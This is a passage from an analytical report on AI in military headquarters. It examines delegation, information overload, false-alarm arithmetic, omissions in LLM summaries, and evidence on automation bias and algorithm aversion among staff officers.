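Having access to information does not give a staff the authority to act on it. Maven also sends each strike request up the chain of command for approval, so a staff that finds a target sooner may still have to wait for permission. The commander has to choose which decisions need approval, and the software then applies that choice thousands of times.

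A division commander who leaves the timing of the crossing to the reserve brigade should turn off related alerts, such as those about each battalion's fuel. But the figures will still be on the screen, and a commander who keeps asking about them can take the decision back without meaning to.

Shared data helps with some of the difficulties of letting subordinates act on their own initiative. Wilcox and Metcalf, drawing on the historian Lawrence Freedman, ask what happens when a subordinate's bold move needs troops from the reserve or a neighbouring unit, or replaces the original aim with a new one. A battalion commander who finds an unguarded ford could see on the shared map that the next battalion has bridging equipment to spare, and ask for it at once. But the commander would still have to understand the purpose of the operation to know whether the division wants a second crossing, because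 the map would not show that.

Centralised control is also fragile. If a division has directed its companies through the network for a week and the enemy then jams it, captains who have grown used to instructions must decide alone. A headquarters that has cut its staff to the minimum would also struggle without the network, because it would have too few people to plot positions and write orders by hand.

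### What junior officers learn from routine work

AI is taking over work that has also trained junior officers. A captain who updates the fuel chart every night learns which battalion reports late and how quickly a moving brigade uses fuel. Years later, as an operations officer, that captain can see that a computed crossing time is impossible. Section chiefs at Fort Polk needed similar knowledge to catch the AI's mistakes.

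Wilcox and Metcalf fear that officers who routinely let machines think for them will lose judgement that takes a career to build. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite research in which people who relied heavily on AI tools had lower scores for critical thinking. This correlation may exist because weaker thinkers rely on the tools more.

Smaller staffs would make the problem worse, whatever officers' thinking habits, because the army would have fewer junior officers from whom to choose its senior planners. Suppose a headquarters has ten captains, and the army later picks the best two as senior planners. If AI leaves work for only two captains, the army would have to promote both. Those two will also have spent their early years reviewing drafts instead of writing them. Jensen and Strohmeyer's designs, above all the Relational Staff, depend more on experience than the present staff does, so they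 would use up expertise without replacing it.

AI might replace some of the lost practice. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, the November 2025 war game at the US Army's staff college led novice planners to apply doctrine more deeply. The faster game also let the students see more plans succeed or fail. A one-day game cannot show whether such practice builds judgement that lasts, or that works without the software.

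Both sides want to change officers' education, but with different emphases. Jensen, in The Conversation, wants officers to learn how AI agents work, including how to build them. He and Strohmeyer cite the 1942 naval battle off Savo Island, when American sailors did not understand how to use their new radars. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think a problem through before they consult AI and, in training, to push models until they fail so that they see the limits.

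A headquarters could have a captain estimate the reserve's crossing time before looking at the computed one and then explain any difference, or it could have the staff write one order by hand in each exercise. These practices take little effort, but they use up some of the hours that AI saves, and they are only possible if the headquarters still has captains.

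## Does AI relieve information overload or move it?

Information overload begins when more information arrives than people can use in the time available, so it depends on rates and deadlines as well as volume. Suppose four analysts at the river each need three minutes to read and log a report, so together they can handle 80 an hour. If 100 an hour arrive, which is roughly what the brigade at Fort Polk received, the backlog grows by 20 every hour. After 12 hours it is 240 reports, and a new report waits three hours before anyone reads it. News that the enemy brigade has passed Phase Line Oak is useful for only two hours, so even analysts who worked without a break would read it too late.

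A headquarters can be overloaded in three ways:

- Too much data: reports, video and sensor readings that nobody has looked at. This falls mostly on analysts.
- Too many alerts: interruptions from software that has already searched the data. These fall on the watch officer.
- Too much text to check: summaries, draft orders and suggested plans that somebody has to verify. This falls on section chiefs and, in the end, on the commander.

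AI helps most clearly with data that would otherwise go unread. But it produces alerts and text in the process, so it can reduce the analysts' work while adding to that of the watch officer and section chiefs. A headquarters can also have too much data and still lack facts it needs, because filtering can't supply information that was never sent, such as a fuel figure a battalion didn't report.

### The case for relief

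The US Army argued publicly for AI as a cure for information overload after Dynamic Front, an exercise in early 2026 in which 23 NATO nations practised passing targets between headquarters and long-range weapons. According to the Army's transcript, *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (Wright, 2026), Brigadier General Steven Carpenter wants his command in Europe to be able to find, track and pass on at least 1,500 targets every 24 hours, or one every 58 seconds. Colonel Jeff Pickler, whose task force is building an AI system for the job, called this "beyond the human scope" and said the Army was "drowning in data". *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (Army Times, 2026) reports that leaders drew on the war in Ukraine to describe how targets could appear faster than a traditional headquarters can process them.

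The 1,500 figure is a goal, which Carpenter attributed to a desire to dominate an opponent rather than merely match one, so part of the overload would come from the command's own ambitions.

After the press conference, Pickler argued that the main benefit of AI was memory rather than reading speed, Business Insider reported in *US Army leaders say soldiers are drowning in so much battlefield data* (2026). In his example, AI connects some shipping reports, a local power cut and a fertiliser delivery, and suggests that somebody may be fuelling missiles. An analyst might need months to make that connection. A simple filter would make it harder, because it would discard reports that look irrelevant on their own.

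Searching for connections among reports can also create work. A set of 1,000 reports contains about 166 million possible groups of three. If one group in a million looked suspicious by chance, analysts would have about 166 false leads to investigate.

The Army has published no results showing how well its system handles this. The software was still in beta testing, and Carpenter said Dynamic Front was not one of the exercises his command uses for experiments. Defense Daily reports that soldiers did use the developing tools there, on simulated threats and targets. Pickler wants the system to agree with a room of analysts on 90–95% of targets. At 1,500 targets a day, that would still leave 75 to 150 disagreements, and the staff could find them only by having analysts assess all 1,500. Agreement also would not show that the system is accurate, since the analysts may be wrong.

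Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue that because too much information makes decisions worse, a force should deliberately give its levels of command different amounts. Under their proposal, detailed data goes up from the field, and software condenses it into structured records of units, places and events. The software then distils those records into short guidance that goes back down, tailored to each recipient. In their example, a battalion commander who might have received 40 updates about collapsed bridges gets one message that the main supply route is compromised and an alternative is recommended within four hours.

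To show how this might work, Matei and Reed describe a design by a retired French general and two French researchers. The commander sets three to five CCIRs. Software gathers incoming data and splits each requirement into parts. Fixed rules trigger alerts about simple matters, such as damage to a bridge, while people and software together assess harder ones, such as a change in the enemy's posture. All alerts appear on one dashboard, where the staff checks their accuracy and adjusts the thresholds.

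The scheme is a proposal, and Matei and Reed do not report a trial of it. They cite a student simulation at West Point in which AI aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing from 11 minutes to 7.7. This is evidence that the aids made the process faster, but it doesn't show whether they reduced the amount anyone had to read.

The proposed measures for judging the scheme have a similar gap. They cover how fast data arrives, how long it takes to become usable, how long decisions take, and how far commanders trust and adopt the recommendations. Suppose one of the 40 bridge reports said that a bridge could still carry light vehicles, and the software left this out. All four measures could improve even though the battalion had lost its best route for ambulances.

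### One real alert in a hundred

Software that watches for set events can replace too much data with too many alerts. Suppose a division's software checks 200 indicators every hour, and each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. In 50 hours it makes 10,000 checks and raises about 100 false alerts. One real event occurs in that time, and the software has a 95% chance of catching it. On average, the watch officer gets about 101 alerts, of which 0.95, or under 1%, are real.

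Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce 100 false alerts when there are thousands of chances for a false alarm and only one for a real one. Statisticians call overlooking this imbalance the base-rate fallacy. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the false ones take 25 hours, or half the time of one officer working around the clock. An officer who saved time by ignoring every second alert would cut the chance of catching the real event from 95% to about 48%.

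The division could change the system in several ways:

| Set-up | False alerts in 50 hours | Chance of catching the event | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 indicators, 1% false-alarm rate | 100 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 50 indicators, 1% false-alarm rate | 25 | 95% | 3.7% |
| 200 indicators, 0.01% false-alarm rate | 1 | 95% | 49% |
| 100 pairs of indicators, 1% each, both needed for an alert | 0.5 | 90% | 64% |

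Dropping three-quarters of the indicators helps, provided the staff keeps the one that would catch the event, but most alerts are still false. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% helps much more. Few sensors are that reliable, but the staff can get a similar effect by requiring two signs together for an alert, such as vehicles on the north road and radio traffic from the same place. Requiring both slightly increases the chance of missing the event.

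The last row assumes the two indicators fail independently. An enemy who sent decoys carrying radios could set off both at once. An enemy could also trigger false alerts for several nights so that the watch officer paid less attention on the night of the attack.

A commander can use the same arithmetic to decide how many requirements to approve. Suppose each requirement has ten indicators, each checked hourly with a 1% false-alarm rate. Each requirement then produces one false alert every ten hours on average. If the watch officer can handle one false alert every two hours, the commander can approve five requirements. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same officer could handle 50, but the division probably wouldn't have enough drones to monitor that many.

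Matei and Reed's three to five CCIRs are therefore reasonable when indicators are fairly unreliable, but no number suits every headquarters. A commander who wants a longer list should first ask how often its indicators give false alarms and how long each alarm takes to check.

### Lessons from cyber security

The closest large body of research on too many alerts comes from security operations centres, where analysts watch computer networks for attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of software that screens these alerts. It cites measurements from one large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, roughly a hundredth of the share in the river example.

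People who work under such conditions develop alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues define analysts as fatigued when they leave too many alerts uninvestigated, treat too many harmless ones as attacks, or judge alerts less accurately as a shift goes on. To cope, analysts skim for alerts the software rates as severe, or write rules that silence whole categories. Attackers can exploit both habits by making an attack look minor or hiding it in a silenced category.

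Software can relieve much of this load. One system in the review groups similar sequences of events so that analysts can judge each group as a whole. It cut their workload by about 90% and almost never underestimated a risk. Another reduced false alerts by 53%. But few of the 87 studies tested software in working control rooms, and many of the others used public data sets.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a worse result for LLMs. For each alert, a model read up to 25 related events and background such as the user's role and usual hours, and decided whether to close it. The model closed about 90% of the false alerts, cutting them from 33 a day to about three. But it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts about real attacks, so 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected disappeared entirely from the analysts' queue. According to Ndichu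 and colleagues, filters in working control rooms must typically miss fewer than 2% of real threats.

The analysts' screens would have looked much better after this filter, because a missing alert is much harder to see than overload. A headquarters that judged the software by how quiet its operations centre had become would have called the trial a success despite the missing alerts.

A division would also find its filter harder to tune than a security centre does, because it has fewer real events to learn from. If a real event occurred every 50 hours, the division would need about six weeks to see 20. It could collect examples faster in exercises, but a filter tuned on an exercise enemy might fail against a real one.

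### More text, and what it leaves out

The time it took to draft documents used to limit how much a staff could produce. When an LLM removes that limit, the work moves to the readers. At two minutes a page, a 20-page AI-assisted summary from the US Army's staff college takes 40 minutes to read, while the three-page kind it replaced took six. If ten people read the longer summary, they spend almost six extra hours in total, which could easily be more time than the writer saved.

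Someone also has to check the AI-generated text. In *Commander and Staff Guide to Data Literacy*, a handbook from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, Hillner tells staffs to always have an expert review what the Army's LLM tools produce. The advice is sensible, but the handbook does not estimate how much expert time this takes.

The time needed to check an AI summary depends on which mistakes the expert is looking for. Suppose an LLM summarises 100 reports in a page of 20 statements, each linked to its source. Reading all the reports would take five hours at three minutes each. Checking the statements takes about 20 minutes at a minute each, which saves the staff more than four and a half hours. But that check finds only wrong statements. If the summary drew on 20 of the reports, finding out whether it missed anything important means reading the other 80, which takes four hours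 and uses up most of the saving. If one of those 80 mattered, an officer who read eight at random would have a 10% chance of finding it.

LLMs that summarise long patient records for busy doctors often leave information out. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions but only five statements that the records did not support. The gap was smaller in another evaluation it cites, where 47% of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, an older model, had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements. Omissions were also the main failing in the MA-Bench test of mission analysis.

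*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested a way to detect omissions in summaries automatically. The method changes one fact in the source and measures whether the summary becomes less likely, as it should if it contains that fact. When comparing a summary that had an omission with a complete one, the method correctly identified the one with the omission 76–83% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. After the researchers allowed for the effect of changes in wording alone, the figure fell to 59–62%. Someone also has to specify which fact to check.

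Lin and colleagues avoid that last problem by learning what matters from summaries that doctors wrote before LLMs were common. Their software predicts which sentences in a record a doctor would have included, then flags the ones missing from the AI summary. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions for each of 25 patients, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten. The tool took under 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents per summary.

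This result is useful, but more than four of the ten flags were false alarms, so the tool replaces some of the checking with another queue of alerts. An army could train a similar tool on old briefings and the reports behind them, but the tool would also learn past staffs' habits, including their neglect of friendly forces. An enemy, unlike a patient's illness, also tries to make important reports look ordinary.

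### What experiments in command posts have measured

Few researchers have directly measured the load on people in command posts. Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026), in *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, came close by using a simulated command centre at Texas A&M University. Thirty-five cadets and student veterans each protected a convoy by watching three large wall displays and a tabletop screen. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. If they missed an important event, or saw it and did not act, the system drew their attention to it. In one session it used only visual cues, such as a flashing red box, and in the other it added a beep and a spoken message.

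With sound, participants noticed 64.3% of major events before the system prompted them, compared with 45.8% without it. They also scored about nine points higher overall on a 100-point scale. But the system had to prompt them equally often in both sessions. Jei and colleagues conclude that people noticed more without deciding any faster. If the same holds in a real headquarters, better alerts will move the delay from noticing an event to working out how to respond.

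The experiment had no session without the system, and the participants were not experienced commanders. Jei and colleagues also asked them to rate their situation awareness, their grasp of what was happening and what might come next, but did not use the ratings in this analysis.

Dantas and colleagues asked four Brazilian Air Force analysts to rate the workload of writing a reconnaissance report by hand. The analysts rated mental demand at 6 out of 7 and effort at 5 out of 7. These scores show that the job is tiring enough to be worth helping with, but nobody has yet repeated the task with the AI tool to see whether it reduces the workload. Checking a machine's report might be lighter work, or it might be just as demanding and more tedious.

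### Remedies

A shorter list of requirements reduces all three kinds of overload, because each requirement brings its own data, alerts and reports. But it misses whatever nobody foresaw, such as Randolph House's trench. A headquarters that cuts its list should keep the rest of its data searchable, so that analysts can still look into questions that aren't on it.

Ranking alerts is safer than deleting them, because a real alert that the software has ranked too low is still in the queue. Riley, Whalen and Zlatkin (2022), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Dynamic Military Information Prioritization*, describe software that ranks messages by the commander's own priorities. It labels each message and each CCIR with topics. For each CCIR, it counts the topics that the message shares, multiplies the count by the CCIR's priority, and adds up the results. Their example has three CCIRs:

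| CCIR | Priority | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Combat within the town | 5 | Combat, town |
| Friendly helicopter enters the town | 2 | Town, helicopter |
| US or friendly casualties | 5 | Casualty |

A report that a sniper has hit an American soldier in the town has the topics combat, casualty and town. It shares two topics with the first CCIR and one with each of the others, so it scores (5 × 2) + (2 × 1) + (5 × 1) = 17. When a CCIR expires, the staff can set its priority to zero, and messages about it drop down the queue.

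However, the formula favours CCIRs with more topics. A friendly casualty outside the town would score only 5, while a routine helicopter flight into the town would score (5 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 9 and rank higher. Dividing each count by the number of topics in the CCIR would correct this case, giving the casualty 5 and the flight 4.5. The topic labels also contain errors. In a test on artificial messages, about one in five of the labels the software assigned was wrong, and it missed about one in nine that it should have assigned. Newer language models would probably do better, but staff would still need to test the ranking on messages whose importance they already knew.

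Ranking works only if someone reads far enough down the list. Ndichu and colleagues report that surveys of computer security centres show ranking by severity alone to be inadequate. They recommend adding context, such as how important the affected computer is. At the river, the equivalent context is the next decision, so a damaged bridge matters more if the reserve brigade is about to cross it.

Jei and colleagues' system also withheld cues when participants were already looking at an event and dealing with it. Headquarters could copy this feature, since a watch officer who is already briefing the commander about Phase Line Oak does not need an alarm about it.

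Links to sources help staff find wrong statements quickly, as the example of the 20 statements shows, but do little to reveal omissions. To find those, staff can check each summary against the commander's approved requirements, which takes a few minutes. For facts outside those requirements, the software could rank the reports it left out, most unusual first, and an analyst could read as many as time allowed.

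Limiting what staffs produce takes the fewest resources of any remedy but may be the hardest to enforce, since every section thinks its own page is worth reading. Hillner advises staffs to ask whether the data already exists before they request a report, to put only the most important content on a dashboard, and to round figures unless the difference would affect a decision. A commander could also set a page limit and require staffs to state which decision each document supports. The officer who shortens a document needs to know that decision well enough to judge what to omit, and should link to what was left out.

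## When do staffs trust the machine too much or too little?

A staff that lets software match, rank and summarise its reports has to accept some output that nobody has fully checked. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it beats the alternatives.

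Automation bias causes errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, people act on wrong output, as when a division commits its reserve because software has mistaken a supply convoy for the enemy's second-echelon brigade. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the software raised no alert. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes a variant in which leaders with too much information to sort themselves put off a decision because the system has not recommended one.

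### Why people stop checking

Checking takes attention, which is scarce in a crisis. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the armed forces, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under heavy mental load. In a crisis, a headquarters therefore relies more on its software and is less able to notice a mistake.

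A run of correct outputs has a similar effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system can therefore let through as many mistakes as a less accurate one. If software is wrong ten times in 100 and the staff catches eight of the errors, two get through. If a new version is wrong five times in 100 but the staff, used to good results, catches only three, two still get through.

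A run of correct identifications is also weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. Software with a 5% error rate has about a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. If all 20 were of moving vehicles in daylight, they are little evidence of how well the software will identify parked vehicles under nets.

Fluent prose makes an LLM's errors harder to notice. A tired captain's draft often looks hurried, which warns the reader to check it, but the brigade at Fort Polk found that an LLM writes a wrong travel time as smoothly as a right one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least. An officer who has had such help may brief a summary confidently and then be unable to answer the commander's first question about it.

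Checks also fail when nobody knows who is responsible for them. Suppose three officers review an AI-written order, and each would catch a given error 70% of the time when working alone. If they check independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one finds it. If each relaxes because two others are checking, and catches it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to 49%, which is lower than the 70% for one officer working alone.

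People may also defer to a system partly to share responsibility and protect themselves from guilt if the decision turns out badly. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe this as "moral buffering" in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*.

### Anchoring and undue distrust

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a first answer, whoever gave it. A staff that starts from a colleague's plan will tend to adjust it instead of looking for a different one, and the same can happen with a plan from an LLM. Automation bias depends on the source, as when an officer accepts a claim from software that he or she would have questioned from a captain.

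Hiding the AI's plan until the staff has made its own keeps the staff from anchoring on it. An officer may still abandon a sound plan because the software then recommends a different one, and that problem needs a different remedy.

Undue distrust can look like good judgement. Suppose an officer is right 70 times in 100 and the software is right 90 times. An officer who overrules the software whenever they disagree will get 20 fewer answers right. But overruling it would be sensible if the 90% had been measured in a desert and the division was fighting in a forest. Nobody can tell whether a staff trusts its software too little without knowing how accurate the software is at the task in hand. *Trusting the Tool* adds that false alarms often cause people to stop using automation, so a headquarters with too many alerts may lead its own staff to distrust the software.

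### Two exercises at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf base much of their concern about bias on two exercises in July 2025. On 18 July, a team played a game set in the Pacific during a course for staff officers of theatre armies, the Army headquarters responsible for whole regions. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using AI at first. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked the AI for solutions. The AI's plan looked sound but ignored resource limits.

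The players noticed the flaw in the plan 30 minutes into the game, but one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that this bias toward trusting the machine delayed needed changes and nearly made the team lose.

Anchoring and automation bias may both have affected the team. It spent the first half hour building on an early plan, and might have focused just as firmly on one from a respected colleague. The remark is a clearer sign of automation bias because the players already knew about the flaw, but the remark came from only one person.

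On 1 July, officers training as Army strategists drafted American policy responses to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the AI raised Taiwan, which the scenario had not mentioned. The lead facilitator noticed the gap and said that students had been leaving Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular topic in the news.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the AI could not supply considerations missing from its input. They do not report whether anyone asked it what the students had overlooked, which would have been a fairer test. The students did not simply defer to the AI, since their final proposal was far less aggressive than its first recommendation.

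Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games "anecdotal and experiential". Neither game had a comparison group, and both used an AI model from 2024. The games are a good source of questions for experiments, but they cannot show how often staffs behave like this.

### Experiments on following advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this subject, a survey of 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training.

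After AI advice, the estimated chance that people would change their answer rose from 20% for those with the least background in AI to a peak of 25% for those with more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a move from distrust to overconfidence and then to a more balanced view.

The figures only loosely support that reading, because switching includes following both good and bad advice. Participants also correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The survey dates from 2022, and people's experience of AI has changed a great deal since.

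Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could confirm the right answer by eye.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
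| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in it. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, which is a sensible cue to follow. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Military education may explain these results, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the cadets were volunteers from one academy and the two groups took the survey three years apart.

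Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's further conclusion, that both groups rejected right advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice, is doubtful. Advice was right about half the time, so roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should have had right advice, and they count 229 rejections. But the cadets could identify 77% of practice aircraft, so they would usually have agreed with right advice from the start. The 229 therefore probably include many trials in which the cadet had no answer to change, and the true rate of rejection is unknown.

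In both surveys, people answered before they saw the advice. Answering first reduces over-reliance, so the results may understate how much staffs over-rely on the software when a briefing opens with its conclusion.

In an Australian experiment, labels imitating the output of image-recognition software made no detectable difference to trainee officers' decisions, whether the labels were right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues showed 81 trainees 12 film clips each, some of them labelled, and asked them to decide whether to fire a remote weapon at a person near friendly troops. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees were confident in what they could see for themselves.

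An experiment of this size could miss a small effect. Staff officers also often lack that alternative. The watch officer at the river cannot see the north road and may know of the enemy column only because the software matched a video with a radio intercept.

The largest military experiments found that personnel distrusted AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close copy of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

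This is hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza that operators approved targets suggested by Lavender, an Israeli system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If commanders tell operators to accept any suggestion above a set score, operators who approve quickly may be following orders rather than showing automation bias. Training them to be sceptical would then change little, because their commanders decided to trust the system.

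Senior American officers also report more trust in AI under some conditions than others. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate hypothetical military uses of AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more when it gathered intelligence than when it carried out strikes, and more when people kept some control. The survey measured opinions, not behavior, so an officer who holds these views may still accept a wrong summary on a night shift.

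The experiments offer little evidence that soldiers habitually defer to machines. But they tested individuals making isolated judgements, who had not seen the aid perform well for weeks and had no queue of reports to clear. Automation bias is much more likely under the conditions in which a staff works.

### Patriot and Aegis

Two older air-defence systems show how an organisation can encourage trust or distrust. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis. Both can track aircraft and missiles, identify threats and fire without human input, though people supervise them.

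The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Training relied on rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistook two coalition aircraft for threats and killed three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the mistaken engagement. Human approval was a weak safeguard because operators had learned to trust the system without question.

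The Navy tended to trust its sailors over the machine. Several sailors work on identifying each contact, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. Relying on sailors did not prevent mistakes either. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels and had warnings of an attack, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

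The comparison suggests that rules and training influence which way a crew errs. It rests on a few accidents, so it cannot show which approach is safer, and the accidents had other causes too. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* notes that the first 30 days of the Iraq war saw nine missile attacks that Patriot might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If batteries had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, they would have faced 41 false threats and nine real ones. The battery that shot down a British Tornado also lacked its communications equipment, which was still in transit.

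Some failures give operators nothing to doubt. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces several military accidents to the way armed forces develop and buy software. In another Patriot accident, the computer lost precision in tracking missiles because it had run for too long without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but did not prioritise it because they doubted crews would run the system for so long. Better contact between crews and engineers could have prevented the accident, but more scepticism among the crew probably could not have.

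### How misplaced trust could change what a staff asks

None of these experiments measured the effect of automation bias on information requirements, so the effects described here are inferences.

A staff might stop asking for information that its software cannot provide. At the river, the software can report the reserve brigade's fuel within seconds, but somebody has to visit the soldiers to find out whether they are too exhausted to attack. If fuel figures are always on the screen and a visit takes half a day, the next list of friendly force information requirements (FFIRs) may include only what the software can report, and omit exhaustion without anyone having decided that it was unimportant.

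*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes a parallel from the Vietnam War that did not involve AI. The American armed forces under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated their counts to please superiors, and the total could not measure the enemy's determination to continue. A later study found that only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure. An organisation can evidently keep collecting a convenient number even when almost none of its commanders consider it effective.

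A staff might also stop collecting evidence that could prove the software wrong. Suppose the software gives a 95% probability that the enemy's second-echelon brigade is on the north road, so the intelligence section moves its only spare drone there from the south road. New reports add detail about the north road, but none could reveal a brigade on the south road. The staff may feel more certain each hour without having tested its main assumption. A commander could guard against this by reserving a few flying hours a day for places where contrary evidence would appear.

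Enemy deception could exploit this trust. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2025) warns that deception can distort the data an AI system uses. One can infer that an enemy might leave its real movements visible for several weeks, so that the division's software built up an excellent record, and then send decoys on the night of the attack. A staff that judged the software by its record would be most confident in it when the decoys misled it.

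Corrupted data could do similar harm. If an intruder altered the times on the engineers' reports, an old report that a bridge was open would look new, and the software would mark that condition as met. Staff who were used to a reliable matrix would have little reason to radio the engineers to check.

### What past results can justify

CSET proposes that commanders examine a system's scope, its data and the way people will use it.

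| Area | What to ask | A possible problem at the river |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Is the system's purpose well defined, and do its users understand it? | Officers use a tool built to summarise reports to predict the enemy's next move |
| Data | Does the training data support the system's conclusions? | The model has seen many tanks but few examples of this enemy crossing a river |
| Human judgement | What can these people and this software do well together, and where will they fail? | A tired watch officer accepts a confident summary without opening the reports |

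On scope, CSET separates predictions that follow physical laws from predictions about people. Software can estimate how long a column needs to drive 20 kilometres. It has a much weaker basis for predicting whether the enemy commander will order the column to move, because nobody can model that choice accurately or observe it directly. Data about war is also scarce, so an analyst who understands the context may do better than a model. On human judgement, CSET warns that whole organisations can be biased, as well as individuals. Leaders who think a system makes decisions easy may give those decisions too little time or too few people.

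Pfaff argues that past reliability cannot justify trust in forecasts and plans. When a model labels an object as a tank, an analyst can look at the image and check, so the model's record can justify trust in it. Nobody can check a plan this way before carrying it out, and even the outcome may not settle whether it was a good one. The alternative is for officers to trust output that matches their experience, but Pfaff warns that this can reinforce their biases.

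Pfaff would instead judge how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data suits the situation, using three measures of fit:

- Representational fit is how far the system makes the battlefield easier to understand. A display that shows the age of the fuel figure does better than one that shows only the figure.
- Inferential fit is how well the system helps people form plausible explanations. An assessment that considers decoys as well as an attack does better than one that considers only the attack.
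- Adaptive fit is how far feedback improves decisions over time. A staff that changes an indicator after a false alert does better than one that merely dismisses the alert.

These examples are only illustrations, but they show why the measures are useful. The measures draw attention to the staff's habits and the design of its displays, which an accuracy score for the model does not cover.

Pfaff's argument against judging software by its past reliability is stronger for plans than for forecasts. Many forecasts prove right or wrong within hours. If software gives a 70% chance on 100 occasions that a column will take a particular road, a staff can check whether the column took it about 70 times. That record would be useful, though less so if the enemy changed tactics. A staff can't score plans this way, so a commander might use the record to decide how far to trust a forecast of the enemy's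 route, but not to decide whether committing the reserve is wise.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Having people decide before they see an AI's recommendation has the best experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, and Wilcox and Metcalf recommend the same for planners. In the game of 18 July, the team turned to the AI as soon as it could, which suggests that a simple delay is not enough. A stricter rule would have the intelligence section write down which road it expects the enemy to take, and why, before it opens the software's assessment. Officers in the brigade that Modern War Institute described did something similar when they talked through a plan before AI turned it into an order.

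The drawback is that people can anchor on their own first answer. When a staff disagrees with the software, it should therefore look for a fact that would settle the disagreement. If the section expects the south road and the software rates the north road as more likely, the next drone flight should go where it would best show which is right.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the drone video lets staff check the output that easily, while three persuasive paragraphs about why the enemy will attack do not. The Israeli experiments suggest that explanations also help when people trust a system too little.

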